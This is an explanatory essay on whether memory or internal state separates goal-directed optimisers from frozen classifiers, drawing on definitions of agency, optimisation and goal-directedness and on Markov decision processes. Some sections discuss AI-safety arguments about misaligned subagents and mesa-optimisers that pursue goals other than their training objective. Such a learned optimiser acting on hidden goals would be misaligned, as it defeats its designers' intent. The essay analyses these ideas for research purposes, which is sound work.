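# Does memory distinguish optimisers from fixed classifiers? State and history in goal-directed behaviour

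## Classifiers, optimisers and what it means to keep state

In computer science, a system is stateful if it retains information about earlier inputs that can affect its later responses, and stateless, or memoryless, if its response depends only on the current input. A square-root function is memoryless because it returns three for nine regardless of what it computed before. A lamp with a single push-button is stateful because the same press turns it on or off depending on whether it was already on. Circuit designers have long distinguished between the two kinds of device, and writers on artificial intelligence have since asked whether the same distinction separates programs that only compute an answer from programs that pursue a goal.

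### Training a classifier, then freezing it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long arithmetic formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a guide to the neural-network software PyTorch, lists the contents of a small image classifier. The network takes in a colour image, passes it through five layers of weights and outputs ten scores, one for each category. The listed sizes add up to 62,006 weights.

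The textbook chapter *Recurrent Neural Networks* gives the formula for a simpler network, with one layer between input and output:

H = φ(X W_xh + b_h)

O = H W_hq + b_q

X is the input written as numbers, the W's are tables of weights, the b's are constants that training also adjusts, and φ is a simple non-linear function (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero). A final operation called softmax turns the scores O into probabilities that sum to one. One run through the formula, from input to output, is a forward pass. *Forward Propagation, Backward Propagation, and Computational Graphs* defines it as calculating and storing the intermediate values, layer by layer. These values, here the numbers in H, are the network's activations.

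Training sets the weights. The training program draws some labelled pictures at random, runs them through the network, and measures how wrong the answers are with a number called the loss. It then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would raise the loss, and nudges the weight the other way. After many thousands of rounds the engineers stop, save the weights and put the network to use without changing them again. What they have then is a frozen classifier:

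y = f(x)

Here x is the picture, y is the label and the weights inside f are constants. The same picture always gets the same label, whatever pictures came before it.

Freezing a network takes some care. Some networks contain dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales activations and keeps running averages of them. Inkawhich warns that users who forget to switch these layers to evaluation mode will get inconsistent results. Dropout makes the outputs vary by chance, without any memory, so varying outputs do not prove that a system has state. The running averages are a minor form of state, because they accumulate from past inputs and affect the outputs in evaluation mode.

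### Two functions instead of one

To describe a system with state, one function is not enough. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, write such a system as a pair:

y_t = f(x_t, s_(t-1)) (the output)

s_t = g(x_t, s_(t-1)) (the next state)

At step t, the system receives the input x_t while holding the state s_(t-1) from the previous step. The function f produces the output, and g produces the state to carry forward. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 19.1*, associate the output function with the question "What should it do?" and the state function with "What should it remember?"

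A subway turnstile is about the smallest useful example. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. Suppose it starts locked.

| Step | Input x_t | State before, s_(t-1) | Output y_t | State after, s_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | push | locked | the arm holds | locked |
| 2 | coin | locked | the lock releases | unlocked |
| 3 | push | unlocked | the arm turns and one person passes | locked |

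The turnstile receives the same push at steps 1 and 3 but responds differently. No function of the form y = f(x) can do that, because it gives each input only one output. So if a system without randomness ever produces two different outputs for the same input, it has state. Failing to see a difference is much weaker evidence that a system has no state. Someone who pushed the arm a hundred times without ever inserting a coin would think the turnstile had no memory.

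The rules f and g stay fixed; only s changes. Like the turnstile, a network of this kind is a state machine when its weights and starting state are fixed, as Mikulik and colleagues note. So "frozen" and "memoryless" are separate properties. The image classifier is both, but a network with frozen weights can still respond differently to the same input depending on earlier inputs. A memoryless system is the special case with only one possible state, so s drops out of both equations.

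### History, policy and the state of the world

A system's history is the full record of what it has received and done. *Agents and Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, distinguishes this history from the system's memory. A rule can map an entire history to the next action, but no machine can run the rule in that form, because it has access only to its current input and its memory, which is what it stored earlier.

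Their example is a program that buys toilet paper for a household. If the price is more than 10 per cent below its 20-day average and the household has under 60 rolls, the program orders 48. Otherwise, it orders 12 if the household has under 12 rolls, and nothing if it has more. To calculate the average, the program could store the last 20 prices and drop the oldest each day. It would need less memory if it stored only an estimated average and moved it a twentieth of the way towards each new price. If the estimate is $2.00 and today's price is $1.60, the new estimate is $1.98. This estimate differs from the true 20-day average because it gives more weight to recent prices and never fully discards old ones, but it is much easier to compute.

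State is usually a compressed history. The compression can lose information that matters, but sometimes it loses nothing useful. Mikulik and colleagues give the example of a gambler facing several slot machines, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. To play as well as possible, the gambler only needs to count the successes and failures on each machine. After a thousand pulls on two machines, the gambler needs just four numbers rather than a record of every pull.

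A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the system observes and its internal state, if it has one. It may be a lookup table, a formula or a long computation, and it may select at random among several actions with set probabilities. A memoryless policy has the same mathematical form as a frozen classifier, y = f(x), except that y is an action instead of a label.

The word "state" has a second common use that causes much confusion. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, often use it to mean the state of the world. In chess, that is the position, which includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is and who may still castle. The position depends on earlier moves, but it is part of the game rather than the program. The program's internal state is whatever the program itself keeps from one turn to the next. A program could keep nothing and read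 the position afresh each turn, and the game would still advance because each move changes the position the program reads next. From here on, "state" without qualification means internal state.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network is a neural network that passes an internal state forward from each step to the next. *Recurrent Neural Networks* obtains one from the simple classifier above by adding a single term:

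H_t = φ(X_t W_xh + H_(t-1) W_hh + b_h)

The calculation now combines the new input with the activations from the previous step, H_(t-1), which have their own table of weights. The weights are the same at every step, so the network does not grow with the length of the sequence. In the chapter's example, a network reads the word "machine" one letter at a time and predicts the next letter; its prediction after "c" also depends on the "m" and "a". The classifier also has a hidden layer, which lies between input and output within one step, but it has no hidden state, which is carried over from an earlier step.

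Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention lets a token use information from the tokens before it. Every token supplies a "key" and a "value", and self-attention compares a later token's "query" with the keys to set how much of each value that token takes in. The model produces one new token per forward pass (one run through the layers), adds it to the text and runs again.

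Whether this counts as keeping state depends on how the system is described. Programs that run transformers normally store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *Cartridges* (2025) notes that this cache grows in proportion to the text. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes text generation as (h_t, o_t) = f(h_(t-1), x_t), where h is the cache, o the result of the current step and x the incoming token. This is the two-function system written as a single function. But the program could instead discard the cache and feed the network the entire text so far for every new token. The results would be the same apart from rounding, and the network would be a memoryless function of an increasingly long input. In both cases, the information about earlier tokens has to persist somewhere, whether in the cache inside the running system or in the text itself.

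Several large recent models combine the two designs. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super as models that alternate attention with recurrent layers. The attention layers keep a growing cache with separate entries for each token. The recurrent layers keep a state of fixed size, in which many tokens contribute to the same numbers and newer material can overwrite older material. To test whether that state makes a difference, Fu and colleagues took pairs of conversations that matched except for a private instruction, copied the recurrent state from one into the other and then asked the same question. The model's preference between the two candidate answers shifted. Copying the state is a more direct test for state than watching outputs, because it changes what the system has kept without changing the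 new input.

### Where state can sit

The examples so far have put information in four different places, and the places differ most in how long the information survives.

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | intermediate results of one forward pass | until the pass ends |
| State carried between steps | a recurrent network's hidden state, a transformer's key-value cache | usually one session or request |
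| A record outside the network | notes, a database, a saved conversation | until someone deletes it |
| Weights | the results of training | until someone trains or edits the network again |

Under the definition used here, activations that are discarded at the end of a pass are not internal state, because nothing from them reaches the next step. They become state when the system carries them forward, as the extra term in the recurrent formula does. Fu and colleagues point out that the serving software also determines whether a model resumes from its old recurrent state or starts from a fresh one. An outside record carries information forward less directly, because the surrounding program has to write it, retrieve it later and put it back into the network's input.

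Surveys classify these places differently. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 218 papers, divides memory into external stores and internal memory, and counts weights, hidden states and caches as internal. *Learning to Remember* (2026) groups key-value caches with weights as "parametric" memory, though it acknowledges that caches usually last only a session. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) separates "latent" memory, which a model carries and updates while running, from "parametric" memory, which is stored in weights or add-on modules.

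The last division is the most useful one for comparing a classifier with an agent, because "memory" in the wide sense covers both what a system retains from training and what it records while running. A frozen classifier retains a great deal from its training pictures, which lets it tell a cat from a lorry, but it retains nothing about the previous picture it classified. Frozen weights influence every output but cannot record anything that happens after training, so a system whose only memory is its frozen weights is memoryless in the sense that matters here.

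### Training keeps state even when its product does not

An optimiser, broadly, is a system that drives some quantity or outcome towards a target. Researchers disagree about whether it must do so by internal search, generating candidates and scoring them. In machine learning, the usual example is the training procedure, which drives the loss down and which programmers call the optimiser. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.optim* describes the optimiser as an object that will "hold the current state" and update the network's weights.

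Training fits the two-function form without strain. The input x_t is a batch of labelled pictures, and the state is the current set of weights together with whatever else the optimiser stores. Inkawhich's example uses a common method called momentum, which keeps a running total v of past adjustments:

v_t = 0.9 v_(t-1) + gradient_t

w_t = w_(t-1) − 0.001 v_t

The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction in which the loss rises. With a momentum factor of 0.9, a batch of pictures from ten steps ago still affects the current adjustment about 35 per cent as strongly as it affected the first one, even though those pictures are no longer in the input. Training without momentum would also be stateful, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

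Inkawhich explains that engineers need only a trained network's learned parameters to use it, but to resume training where they stopped, they must also save the optimiser's state. The resulting file is often two to three times the size of the model alone. Once training is over, they can discard the optimiser's state. The 62,006 numbers in the small image classifier were part of a changing state during training, but they are constants in the finished classifier, which is a memoryless function.

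Some writers hold that keeping state separates an optimiser or an agent from a mere function, and a 2018 argument about classifiers depends on this point. Others define optimisers and agents without mentioning memory. State may be necessary for goal-directed behaviour, sufficient for it, or only helpful. Which of these is true may depend on what the state is for and where the system keeps it.

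## The proposal that memory makes an agent, and definitions that disagree

*Conditions under which misaligned subagents can (not) arise in classifiers* appeared on 11 July 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Training searches a huge number of possible networks for one that performs well. The network it finds might work by running a smaller process inside itself, and that process might have its own goals. The post examines when this could happen in a program that only sorts inputs into categories.

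### From memory to safe classifiers

The author defines an agent as a function that takes an input and an internal state and returns an action and a new internal state. This is the two-function system of the previous section with f and g combined into one. Plants and bacteria fit the definition, and the author accepts that many things that fit it have no consistent goals. The definition is deliberately broad. The author thinks it covers basically everything that could be dangerous, so an AI system outside it is very probably safe.

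A misaligned subagent, in the post's terms, is an agent that runs as part of a larger function and whose goals differ from the criterion training used to select that function. For example, suppose training rewards a program for predicting what people will do, and the program it selects works by simulating people in great detail. The simulated people are agents with ordinary human goals, which do not include predicting human actions.

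The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Memory improves performance only if what a system has stored is good evidence about what will happen next or what to do next. The author also puts this as a condition on the inputs: almost every input must be highly correlated with the one before it.
2. A training process strong enough to find a good classifier does not lean towards or away from classifiers that contain misaligned subagents. The chance of getting one therefore depends on how common they are among the classifiers that perform well.
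3. So if most good classifiers for a task contain misaligned subagents, the task must include important subtasks with highly correlated inputs.
4. Such subtasks very probably involve modelling how things change through time, as in following a video or working out what a paragraph means.
5. Many difficult and interesting tasks do not depend on modelling change.
6. For those tasks, training is very unlikely to produce a classifier with a misaligned subagent inside.

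The author presents step 2 as an assumption and steps 4 and 5 as intuitions.

A frozen classifier keeps nothing from one picture to the next, so any subagent inside it that had a memory would have to do all its work while the network processed a single picture. Its inputs would be the network's intermediate results, and its memory would be lost once the network produced a label.

The condition about correlated inputs in step 1 is too strong. Suppose a machine watches a series of fair coin tosses and must report, after each toss, whether the number of heads so far is odd or even. The tosses are uncorrelated, yet a machine with one bit of memory is always right, while a memoryless machine is right only about half the time. The looser wording, about evidence for what to do next, covers this case. But it makes step 4 harder to reach, because keeping a tally of heads takes hardly any modelling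 of the world.

The conclusion also gives little reassurance about language models, because understanding a paragraph is one of the paper's examples of a task that requires modelling change.

### Two objections and the author's answer

A commenter on the post replied that training might find an agent even where memory does not help. A goal and a method for pursuing it are often much easier to specify than the full solution. For example, the rules of chess and a basic search procedure fit on a few pages, but a table of the best move in every position would not fit in any computer. A training process that tends to find simple programs could therefore find the agent first.

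The commenter also pointed out that agent-like solutions exist for every task, including classification. For example, a function could run an agent on the picture and return the label it chooses. Unless engineers have deliberately excluded such functions, training might find one.

The author conceded that the candidates will always include some agents, but held that training is very unlikely to pick one if steps 1 and 2 are true. The author had the opposite intuition about simplicity. Plain functions should be easier to find than agents, because a function that does A should be easier to find than one that does both A and B.

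The existence of agents among the candidates barely weakens an argument about probabilities. The point about simplicity is more serious, because it means training could favour agents for reasons unrelated to whether memory is useful. Neither side offered evidence, and they meant different things by "agent". The commenter meant a goal plus an optimisation process, while the author's definition requires only a state that changes. A short program that pursues a goal is some evidence that pursuing goals is a simple way to solve problems, but we can infer little about memory from it.

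### Three separate claims about memory

The post combines three claims that need separate tests:

- Memory is sufficient for agency: anything with memory is an agent.
- Memory is necessary for agency: nothing without memory is an agent.
- Memory makes agency more likely.

The definition makes memory both necessary and sufficient for agency, while the six-step argument is mostly about likelihood. Necessity matters most for safety, because a test that passes a dangerous machine is worse than one that wastes some effort by flagging a few harmless machines as possible agents.

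The claim that memory is sufficient for agency is easy to reject. The subway turnstile from the previous section keeps track of whether someone has paid, so it counts as an agent under the post's definition. A tape recorder stores far more, perhaps an hour of sound, and pressing the same button produces different output depending on what it recorded earlier. Yet few people would say that a tape recorder is trying to achieve anything.

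The turnstile's purpose is to collect fares, but its memory does not supply that purpose. Consider all the machines with two states, two inputs and two possible outputs. Each of the four combinations of state and input needs an output and a next state, which can be chosen in four ways, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible machines. If they all start in the same state, 144 of them can respond in two different ways to the same input, so they have memory by the test in the previous section. Only a few of these would work as turnstiles. Most of the others would let people through without paying or block people who had paid.

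Storing information is not enough to make a system an agent, even by the very generous standards of Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*. They allow that a system of four electrons could in principle be an agent, but they require an agent to organise the information it stores into some kind of model and use it in later interactions with its surroundings.

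### Writers who require memory

Several writers treat memory as necessary but add other conditions. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) requires an agent, at minimum, to have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and maintain a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. The last requirement rules out any model that processes each input independently.

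Bent excludes basic classifiers too, but mainly because they do not intervene in their environment or pursue goals. Giving them a memory would not be enough to make them agents. Bent drew the requirements from recurring themes in earlier literature, which is a sensible way to standardise a word but does not show that a system without memory cannot pursue a goal. One trait that Bent takes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook is that an agent persists over a prolonged period, but something can persist without remembering anything.

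In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) defines an agent by four components: a goal, a "policy generator" that works out courses of action while the system runs, a memory that persists across interactions, and an interface to an environment. Foster says a stateless language model is not an agent, because it has no such memory and does not pursue goals across interactions. The same model can become part of an agent if a surrounding program runs it in a loop and stores what happens.

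However, Foster puts more weight on the policy generator than on the memory. The paper also excludes Kubernetes operators, which are programs that compare the actual state of a computer system with the desired state and correct any difference. An operator's developer wrote its corrective rules in advance, and keeping more records would not change that. Foster describes a continuum from fixed procedures, through planners, to systems that generate their policies freely at runtime, and memory alone does not move a system along it.

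The physicist Hans Briegel's position is less clear. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (2011) describes an agent as a system "endowed with some memory" in continuous feedback with its environment. The memory is a network of "clips", or fragments of past experience, and the agent moves through them partly at random, which lets it simulate situations it has never met. But the paper doesn't mention memory when it defines intelligence as the ability to perceive and act on an environment in ways that maximise the chances of success.

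In a note in his 2011 preprint *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, Briegel allows that an agent's input may consist of its entire history of perceptions. A system that received its whole history each time would not need to store any of it. Barzegar and colleagues, citing a later paper by Briegel, place "simple reflexes to environmental stimuli" at one end of a spectrum of agency and the simulation of future situations at the other. On that reading, memory makes an agent more sophisticated, but a system with only reflexes is already on the spectrum.

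*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives three criteria for agenthood, all of which mention state but not memory. An interactive system responds to a stimulus by changing state, an autonomous one can change state without a stimulus, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which its state changes. The criteria are applied at a chosen "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer decides to track, so a change of state could be a change of position or colour. Adaptability comes closest to requiring memory, because a system whose past interactions alter its future rules must have kept something from them.

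Whether a machine seems to change its rules or only its state depends on how much of it the observer can see. In the early 1960s Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, built a noughts-and-crosses player out of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position. Each box held coloured beads that stood for moves, and Michie drew a bead at random to choose a move. After a win he added beads for the moves played, and after a loss he removed some. An observer who sees only the games can describe this process as learning, because the machine's rule of play changes, while one who looks inside the boxes can describe the same process as remembering, because the rule "draw a bead" stays fixed and only the beads change.

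A requirement for memory can also be so weak that almost anything meets it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth give every agent an internal belief state, and they count even a simple thermostat as an agent. The most basic thermostat has nothing to remember, so its belief state can hold little more than the current temperature reading.

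### Writers who do not

Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, treats anything that perceives its environment and acts on it as an agent. This is much looser than the list of traits that Bent takes from the same book. The most basic type is the simple reflex agent, which chooses its action from the current perception alone. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. More elaborate types also have internal state. Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents and Multi Agent Systems* (2024) reproduces Russell and Norvig's diagram of one such type, the "utility-based" agent, which uses its internal state and a model of how the world changes to work out which action leads to the best expected result. The textbook's examples of agents also include a program that sorts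 satellite images into categories.

AI safety researchers have argued more about the word "optimiser", often using a bottle cap as the test case. Under one definition, a system optimises a quantity if the quantity ends up much higher than it would without the system. The researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that this makes a bottle cap an optimiser, because far more water stays in a bottle with a cap on. He also pointed out that it makes the human liver an optimiser of its owner's bank balance, because someone whose liver stopped working would soon stop earning money. Requiring memory would exclude the cap but not the liver, which stores sugar after meals and releases it later.

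In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues avoid both results by defining an optimiser by its algorithm instead of its effects. They count a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap does not qualify, because the search was done by its human designer and not by the cap. Training optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the finished classifier does not generally optimise anything. If training produces a network that runs an internal search of this kind, they call it a mesa-optimiser. The definition does not mention memory, although they say elsewhere that retained state can help a network to search. They acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a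 system to have a coherent objective.

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that this definition covers only half of what people mean by optimisation. In selection, such as training a network, a process can try many candidates, get feedback on each and keep the best. In control, a system gets only one path through the world and must steer as it goes. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot try several routes and then choose the one that hit. A thermostat is a simple controller, and plants are like very complex thermostats, with no target written down inside them. A chess program is a controller with selection inside, because each move counts in the real game but the program chooses it by examining many possible moves.

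Demski thinks controllers start to seem like agents before they begin to search, which would put some agent-like controllers outside Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Memory does not mark the point where they start to seem like agents either. A missile may keep a simple model of where its target is, but a thermostat can work from the current reading alone. Demski offers the two categories as loose clusters and says he is still somewhat confused about them.

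### Convergence as a kind of forgetting

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) considers the whole physical system rather than looking for a part that does the optimising. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed.

One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x = 1.0, and repeatedly adjusts x to reduce the error (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites x halfway through, the program continues from the new number and still reaches 1.41421..., given enough time. The previous section used a square-root function as its example of a memoryless system. Flint's program shows that such a function can have state while it runs, since each guess is computed from the last one, and still give the same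 answer on every call.

A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also satisfies the definition. It has a position and a velocity but no record of anything and no representation of the bottom. Adding a robot designed to get the ball there makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Flint treats the difference between the two systems as one of degree.

A bottle cap fails the test because the water merely stays where it is, and nothing tends to bring it back if a little gets out. Flint also says that a feed-forward network that identifies faces is not an optimising system. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver, as one part of an optimising system, is doing the optimising, much as it would be to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

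Flint's examples of systems that don't optimise pose a problem for the view that memory is the key ingredient of an optimiser. A satellite that gets a small push moves into a different orbit and stays there. Its path keeps a trace of the push indefinitely, which is why Flint does not count it as an optimising system. The square-root program reaches exactly the same answer whether or not it is disturbed, so its output contains no trace of the disturbance. A system has to lose the effects of disturbances to converge on a target. In a complicated world, a controller may need memory as a means of cancelling those effects.

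### Measuring goals from behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, scores how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

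Their simplest example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes one way or the other. To calculate its score, they:

1. Assign a value to each outcome, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Construct a family of model mice that pursue this goal with every possible level of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, a model mouse picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected value), where a higher β means more skill.
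3. Find the model mouse that best predicts the real one, and take the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the real mouse's choices.
4. Subtract the same average for a coin flip, which is log(1/2) = −0.69.

If the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model has β = log 2 and an average log-probability of −0.50. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

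The mouse with the maximum score needs no memory, because a fixed rule from what it sees to where it goes is enough. If the score is a fair measure of goal-directedness, then goal-directedness doesn't require memory, at least in a world this simple.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. An image classifier cannot change whether a photograph shows a cat, so it scores zero for a goal defined only on what the photograph shows. But it does affect whether its label is correct, so even a frozen classifier can look strongly goal-directed if the observer chooses correct labelling as the goal. With ten categories, random guessing has an average log-probability of log(1/10) = −2.30, and the score is the improvement over that baseline. A classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time scores about 1.76 out of a maximum of 2.30.

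MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on which goals and variables the observer considers. If the set of possible goals is flexible enough, every deterministic system gets the top score for producing exactly the outputs it does produce. If the observer leaves out the variable that a system actually steers, the score will be too low. They therefore treat the score as measuring the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and note that a low score does not rule out a goal.

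Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are easy to handle. If a stone replaces the mouse, random and optimal behaviour look the same because the stone cannot move, but they accept that the zero score for goals beyond a system's influence may already cover this case. Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry. Its run fits all three goals equally well, and separating them would take further experiments and precise definitions of each goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the calculations become intractable once several agents respond to one another.

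This objection makes memory look more attractive as a criterion, since researchers can test for memory without first agreeing on a system's goals. Fu and colleagues did so when they copied a model's recurrent state from one conversation to another. But passing such a test does not necessarily make a system an agent, since the tape recorder would pass too.

### Four cases compared

The table applies these definitions to a bottle cap, a thermostat, a frozen image classifier and a chess engine. The thermostat is the simplest kind, which turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. Some verdicts are taken from the sources, such as those on the bottle cap by Hubinger and colleagues, by Demski and by Flint. The others follow from the definitions as written.

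| Definition | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Frozen image classifier | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 post: input and memory to action and new memory | no | no | no | yes, if it keeps anything between moves |
| Bent: impact, planned pursuit of goals, persistent state | no | no | no | yes, if it keeps track of the game |
| Foster: goal, policy generator, memory, environment | no | no | no | no, because it plans within a fixed model |
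| Floridi and Sanders: interactive, autonomous, adaptable | no | no | no | only if it learns from its games |
| Russell and Norvig: perceives and acts | no | yes | yes, if a label counts as an action | yes |
| Hubinger and colleagues: internal search | no | no | generally no | yes |
| Demski: selection or control | neither | control | neither | control, with selection inside |
| Flint: convergence despite disturbance | no | yes, together with the room | no | yes, if it wins from a wide range of positions |
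| MacDermott and colleagues: a goal predicts the choices | zero | high for room temperature | high for correct labels | high for winning, if it plays well |

None of the definitions counts the bottle cap as an agent. The chess engine meets most of them, and the two that are hardest for it to meet require more than memory. Foster requires a system to work out for itself what its tools and surroundings can do, and Floridi and Sanders require it to change its own rules.

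The definitions split most evenly over the thermostat, and memory explains little of the split. Bent rejects it because it does not plan, Foster because a designer fixed its rule in advance, and Hubinger and colleagues because it does not search. Adding memory would not change any of those verdicts. Many real thermostats do have one bit of memory. They turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and leave it as it was in between. That bit makes the thermostat an agent under the 2018 definition, but in practice it stops the heating from switching on and off every few seconds, and the room stays at about 20 degrees with or without it.

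Most of the definitions exclude the image classifier, but for different reasons. It keeps nothing from one picture to the next, runs no search, gets no feedback from its surroundings and usually has no direct effect on them. A chess engine in the middle of a game typically differs in all four respects, so comparing the two cannot show which feature matters. A better test would change one feature at a time, for instance by letting a fixed rule with no memory act repeatedly on a world that responds.

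## What a system without memory can achieve

If a system can see everything relevant about its situation each time it acts, a memoryless policy can achieve a goal as well as any policy with memory. This is a standard result about Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of sequences of decisions. It implies that a system without memory can be an agent, at least if agency is judged by how well a system achieves a goal.

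### Why one fixed rule is enough

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions available in each state, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). The process is "Markov" because these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the world reached that state. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible, where a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now.

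Take a cleaning robot whose battery is full, low or flat:

| Battery | Action | Reward | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| full | clean | 10 | low |
| full | wait | 0 | full |
| low | clean | 10 | flat |
| low | recharge | 0 | full |
| flat | call for help | −20 | full |

Let V(s) be the largest discounted total that the robot can expect from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

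V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In words, a state is worth the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

We can solve the equation by guessing and correcting. Start with V = 0 for all three states and calculate the right-hand side. Cleaning on a low battery looks best in this first round, by 10 to 0, because the calculation covers only one step. In the second round it scores 10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −8, while recharging scores 0.9 × 10 = 9. Each round shrinks the largest remaining error by at least a tenth, so the numbers settle on a single solution:

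V(full) = 10 + 0.9 × V(low) = 52.6

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(full) = 47.4

V(flat) = −20 + 0.9 × V(full) = 27.4

Cleaning on a low battery would now be worth only 10 + 0.9 × 27.4 = 34.6, so the robot should recharge. The best policy is a table with three entries: clean when the battery is full, recharge when it is low, and call for help when it is flat.

A rival robot that remembered everything that had ever happened to it could do no better. At step 99 it must still pick one of the actions in the table, and that action brings the same reward and the same next state as it would for a robot with no records. If the rival can get no more than V from step 100 onwards, the most it can get from step 99 is the maximum in the Bellman equation, which is V again. The same reasoning applies to step 98, and so on back to the start. Discounting makes the assumption about step 100 onwards harmless. No reward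 here is larger than 20, so everything from step 100 onwards adds at most about 0.005 to the total, discounted to the start, and we can make that figure as small as we like by starting the argument at a later step.

The proof requires several conditions. The robot must observe the true state of its battery, because a faulty gauge would make the state only partially observable, and memory can help in that case. Rewards must depend only on the present state and action. Every state must have a best action, which is guaranteed when there are finitely many states and actions. Finally, there must be no deadline, because a deadline can make the best action depend on the time left. For example, if the owner plans to scrap the robot after the next step, it should clean even on a low battery. Adding a clock to the observation would solve this problem without memory.

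The theorem guarantees that some memoryless policy is optimal, but other optimal policies may use memory. It doesn't cover how large the table is or how to find it, and both are serious obstacles for chess.

### What a chess program keeps between moves

A chess program seems to carry a plan from one move to the next, so it is a good test of whether memory distinguishes optimisers from fixed classifiers. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) models chess as a Markov decision process with no discounting (γ = 1) and no reward until the game ends. Memoryless play can be optimal even with two players and no discounting, because both players see everything and we can work backwards from the final positions.

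But the state of a chess game includes more than the pieces on the board. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) also lists whose turn it is, castling rights, whether an en passant capture is available, and the information needed for the draw rules. A king that has moved away and come back looks the same as one that never moved, but only the second may castle. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, or when the same position occurs for the third time.

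Most of this fits into a short line of text, but a program also needs a list of earlier positions to apply the repetition rule. It can clear the list after any capture or pawn move, since no earlier position can then come back.

Many chess engines also store the scores of positions they have already examined. Engines that build a search tree of possible moves and replies can keep the branch that the game followed and drop the rest. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the tree in the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero stores three numbers for each move: the network's initial estimate of how promising it is, how often the search has visited it, and the average value of the positions below it.

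| What the program keeps | What it is for | Can the program rebuild it from the pieces on the board? |
|---|---|---|
| scores of positions already examined | avoiding repeated work | yes, by searching again |
| the surviving branch of the search tree | a head start on the next move | yes, by searching again |
| castling and en passant rights, fifty-move count | applying the rules | no |
| positions since the last capture or pawn move | the repetition rule | no |

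An engine that lost the first two between moves would need more time to play equally well, but it would still play to win. The last two contain facts about the game that the board doesn't show. The engine doesn't need to store these either, because the program that runs the match can send it the full list of moves each turn. An engine that cleared its own tables after every move and received the game record again each turn would no longer be an agent under the 2018 definition, but it would play almost the same chess.

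Chess also shows a weakness in the 2018 argument, which uses correlation between inputs as a guide to when memory helps. Successive chess positions are highly correlated, since only a piece or two moves each turn. But memory adds little, because the current position already contains nearly all the relevant information from earlier ones. Memory helps only when the past provides relevant information that the present input lacks.

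### Chess from a frozen classifier

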